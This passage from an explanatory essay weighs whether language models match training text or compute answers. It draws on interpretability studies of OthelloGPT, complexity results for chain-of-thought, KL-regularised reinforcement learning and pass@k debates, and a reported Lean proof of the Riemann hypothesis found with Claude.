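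The researchers did not look for the mechanism inside the models. Training may have made the representation of City 50337 more like that of Paris, because the weights already connected Paris with roughly the right distances. The answer would then still depend on similarity, but between the representations of two places rather than between two texts.

### Can the matching account be wrong?

We can describe any program as matching if we define similarity abstractly enough, so someone who favors the matching account could accept all of these results and still say that the models are matching at a more abstract level. For example, we could define two inputs as similar whenever the program gives them the same output. By this definition, a pocket calculator answers 27 + 35 by matching it with 60 + 2. This description would fit a calculator whatever it did, so it contains no information about calculators.

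The claim that a network has a "world model" can be empty in the same way. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a world model is trivial to find if any function may translate hidden states into states of the world. They therefore require the function to come from a class of simple functions, such as linear ones, and the class to be chosen beforehand. They also require that no equally simple function could have read the same information directly from the input. Garg similarly recommends stating the comparison before seeing any probe scores.

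A text-matching explanation needs the same restrictions. It has to specify, before anyone sees the output, the features compared, the measure of similarity, the stored items used and how those items produce an answer. Versions this specific can be proven wrong, and two of them, the backoff rule and the kNN lookup, failed to reproduce language models' own predictions. Removing the five frequencies from the finished modular addition network destroyed its answers to its training problems. Those answers should have stayed intact if the network had been retrieving them from stored copies.

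A more abstract version of text matching does predict every answer of the addition network. It treats two problems as similar when their sums are equal modulo 113. Each sum belongs to about 34 training problems on average, and copying the answer from any of them gives the right result. But finding those problems requires adding the two numbers first, so the stored answers contribute nothing. Similarly, two Othello games have the same legal moves if they lead to the same board with the same player to move, but checking that the boards match requires working out all the flips.

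The matching account explains a model's behavior only to the extent that measuring similarity is easier than doing the task. It explains a lot about an induction head, which looks for an identical token, and about Claude's table of last digits. It explains much less when computing the features is the hard part. For the Dallas prompt, an account based on the wording would predict "Austin" however the Texas features are changed, because the wording stays the same. An account based on internal features could predict "Sacramento" if it named the Texas features and their role beforehand, but calling it "matching" would add nothing to the explanation that Lindsey and colleagues gave.

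### Bundles of narrow rules

A model can do more than match text without having learned a general algorithm. In Othello, one rule about enclosing discs covers every square and direction, but the model seems to use many small rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree that asks at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The paper describes one neuron, found in earlier work, that responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied.

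The researchers then switched off the neurons tied to one pattern that makes a particular square legal. They did this for 48 non-central squares. When that pattern was present, the model's probability for the square fell below a tenth of its original level in 34% of cases. When a different pattern made the same square legal, it fell that far in 8% of cases. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but the model usually had other ways to recognize the move.

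The model may also sometimes predict legal moves without using its full representation of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that from about the thirtieth move onward, the correct legal moves were often readable in an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler cues may be enough when few empty squares are left. Changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so the model apparently uses both the board and simpler cues.

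A narrow rule, such as one about B4 and C4, is not a stored passage, because it also works in games that nobody has played. But a set of such rules can have gaps. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% by move 58. The paper also describes an earlier study of a model trained on championship games, a much smaller collection. That model predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

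*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) looked for similar gaps in models trained to predict orbits. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on Newton's forces when it extrapolates from a small amount of new data. Instead, the models behaved as if they had learned separate heuristics for each task, which did not carry over to new ones. Models that did better on this test also performed better when researchers fine-tuned them for new tasks that depend on the same underlying rules.

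## What do written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning add?

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it can carry out longer computations than it could in producing a single token. Reinforcement learning changes the goal of training from producing text that people would probably write to producing text that earns a reward. Both make it harder to describe a model as continuing its training text, though neither shows how the model computes a given token.

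### Written steps as working memory

The number of layers limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence while computing a token. A hidden state can draw only on results from lower layers, so in the largest GPT-3, information passes through at most 96 blocks between the prompt and the next-token distribution. A longer prompt adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, but no layers.

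Writing a token gets around this limit. The token is processed by all the layers at the next position, so a result from the last layer at one position can influence the first layer at the next. The written text thus works as a memory for intermediate results. Later positions can also use earlier hidden states, but only in higher layers. For example, a state from layer 50 can affect layer 51 at later positions, but it can reach layer 1 only through the text.

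Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, illustrate the need for such a memory with the problem of working out where one of five balls ends up after a series of swaps described in a text. Suppose the balls start in the order A B C D E, and the swaps are between places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. A model that writes down the order after each swap produces C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A. To write each line, it needs only the previous line and one swap, however long the series is. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its layers.

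The model could combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of going through the series one swap at a time. This would take 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps. But a longer series still needs more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

### What transformers can compute with and without written steps

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of a fixed depth whose gates can count their active inputs and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. The swap problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking task in this family can be converted into tracking five or more objects. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the swap problem for every length, the two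 classes would be the same.

Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ, but no one has proved it, and the limit on transformers depends on it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is not even known whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the limit changes when a decoder-only model can write intermediate tokens.

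| Written steps for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need only a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize, which covers the swaps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

(For standard softmax attention, Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a logarithmic number of steps leaves the model within TC⁰.)

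The proof for the third row describes a transformer that writes one state per step. In the swaps example, the latest token holds the current order of the balls. An attention head finds the next swap in the prompt, and a feed-forward layer supplies the resulting order. Five balls have 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so the feed-forward layer needs a table of 1,200 entries. With that table, the model could handle any of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible series of 100 swaps.

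Both operations in this construction are lookups, one in the prompt and one in the weights. Together the steps carry out a general algorithm, though each one could reasonably be described as matching. Merrill and Sabharwal extend the construction to any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one written token for each step of the machine. So even if every token came from a lookup, this alone would not limit the model to repeating or lightly editing text.

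The construction uses an idealized form of attention, a slightly unusual form of layer normalization, and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them.

### Removing the written reasoning

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the swap problem with 60 possible orders, so guessing is right 1.67% of the time. Models that wrote the current order after every step answered correctly at all lengths up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

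Other models had to give the running result at each position without writing anything. They stayed correct for about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Models trained to write only some of the intermediate results stayed at chance. Depth alone probably doesn't explain this failure, since the four-layer models could combine about 30 steps in one pass. The models that failed may not have learned the method in training.

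Large models also fall well short of what the theorems allow. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, was given the same problem in words. When it could finish its reasoning, it was right 62% of the time with four steps and 29% with eight. Beyond eight steps, its accuracy never exceeded 7.5%.

Replacing Qwen3-32B's reasoning with filler lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 contest problems by 82 percentage points. The same replacement lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems. Some of this loss may come from the unfamiliarity of answering right after meaningless text. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. The last step was therefore close to copying the answer from the context, after the model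 had worked it out over the many tokens before.

These experiments show that the written text affects the answer, but it does not necessarily describe how the model computed each token. For example, Claude's explanation that it carried the one when adding did not match the two paths that researchers found inside it.

### From likely text to rewarded text

Training on raw text teaches a model to predict what a writer wrote next, including mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and a program or a second model gives each one a score called the reward. For a math problem, the reward could be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

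If the average reward were all that mattered, the best possible model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring answers, and to a single one if there were no ties. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. With π₀ for the original distribution over whole answers x, π for the new one and r(x) for the reward, training maximizes

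average of r(x) under π − β KL(π, π₀)

KL is the divergence between the two distributions, and β sets how much the penalty counts. The best possible distribution is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same short proof. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

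For example, suppose a model has two possible answers to a question. The wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, and the right answer has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the right answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2) = 7.39, which gives 0.739, while the wrong answer's probability stays at 0.9. Dividing by the total of 1.639 gives 0.45 for the right answer and 0.55 for the wrong one.

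| β | Factor for the right answer | New probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 |

The model still produces one token at a time, so the reward for whole answers has to change its next-token distributions. Under π\*, each token's probability is its old probability times the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's continuations from that token, normalized. Suppose the original model starts its answer with "Clearly" 80% of the time and "Check" 20% of the time, and these openings lead to the right answer in 10% and 50% of cases. With β = 0.5, the averages are 1.64 and 4.19, and the probability of "Check" rises from 0.20 to 0.39. The new probability also depends on how often each opening leads to the right answer, so it no longer estimates how often people begin with "Check".

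The formula describes the best possible result, which training may not reach. Under the formula, an answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but a softmax gives every token some probability, so even very unlikely answers can become likely. With β = 0.04, an answer that starts at one in a billion would rise to about 0.99. In practice, though, training would need around a billion attempts to produce that answer and reward it.

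### Selecting old abilities or creating new ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Their evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

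Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

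With 128 attempts, the base model could sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, which would inflate its score. The researchers therefore read its solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved every one within 64 attempts. But the paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

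With rewards of 0 and 1, π\* raises the total probability of correct answers to every problem that the base model sometimes solves, so pass@k should rise at every k. The fall in pass@k at large k must therefore come from how training works in practice, not from the reward formula. Yue and colleagues left out the KL penalty in their own runs, but its absence doesn't explain the fall, because adding a small one made pass@128 much lower. One possible cause is that training on one problem changes weights that the model uses for others.

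Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why standard methods have trouble going beyond what the base model can do. A widely used method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

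If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero (a tiny constant prevents division by zero). Such problems then have no effect on the model's weights, even though they are the ones it most needs to learn from.

Cai and colleagues added a few solutions from a teacher model for problems at the edge of the model's ability, then applied reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that a model can exceed its base model's limit, but some of what it learned came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises pass@k at every k.

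Other replies look at whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems improved on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights got 69.4% of these right, compared with 40.3% after training on the single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the game Countdown, in which the player reaches a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. After reinforcement learning alone, the models handled more numbers than in training and found expressions with new structures, though some structures remained difficult.

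There is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models entirely new strategies. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned to solve problems by working forward, backward or both. Reinforcement learning helped them use these strategies on longer problems, but models that had learned only one strategy did not acquire the other. In *OMEGA* (2025), trained models did well on individual mathematical skills, but their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new kind of solution. However, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which trained models produced solutions absent from the base model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also disputes the view that this training only selects from what the base model can already do.

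Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. If a base model would find a solution once in a billion attempts, the solution is in its distribution, but in practice nobody could have used the model to find it. These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mainly selects and extends what a model can already do. But they used small models and fairly short training, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result.

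Neither position supports the view that models retrieve answers from training text. If a base model solves an unfamiliar problem in one of 64 attempts, saying that training made the solution more likely doesn't explain how the model produced it.

### A proof that no training text contained

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, had never been proved. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It came with a four-page note and no conventional paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

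The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independently written programs had checked it. Two tools also confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that separate checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

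No proof existed before this one, so the training text could not have contained it. The output as a whole therefore cannot be a passage from the training text or a light revision of one. However, the proof builds on Mathlib and on published theorems, and many of its lines may closely resemble existing code. As with the table of swaps, familiar steps can be combined into a result that nobody has written before.

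The achievement also came from a system that included Alpöge and Lean as well as Claude. A checker can make a model that often proposes wrong steps far more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof needs 100 steps and a model proposes a suitable next step 5% of the time. Without checking, the chance of getting all 100 right in a row is about 1 in 10¹³⁰. If a checker immediately rejected every unsuitable step, the model would need about 20 attempts per step, or 2,000 in total.

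Lean can do only part of this, because it checks whether a step is valid, not whether it helps complete the proof. Infinitely many valid steps contribute nothing to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude and Alpöge had to choose among the valid steps. The finished proof doesn't show how they divided that work, or whether Claude's part depended on abilities from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

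A correct proof shows little about how the model computed any single token, just as a correct sum showed little about the mechanism in the dispute over modular addition. Claude could have produced the same line of Lean by recalling a lemma, adapting a similar argument or working out something new. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change Claude's internal features at that step and measure the effect, as they did in the example about the capital of Texas. The mathematics is also not yet fully explained in ordinary terms. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22, but it still reduced the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proved none of them outright.
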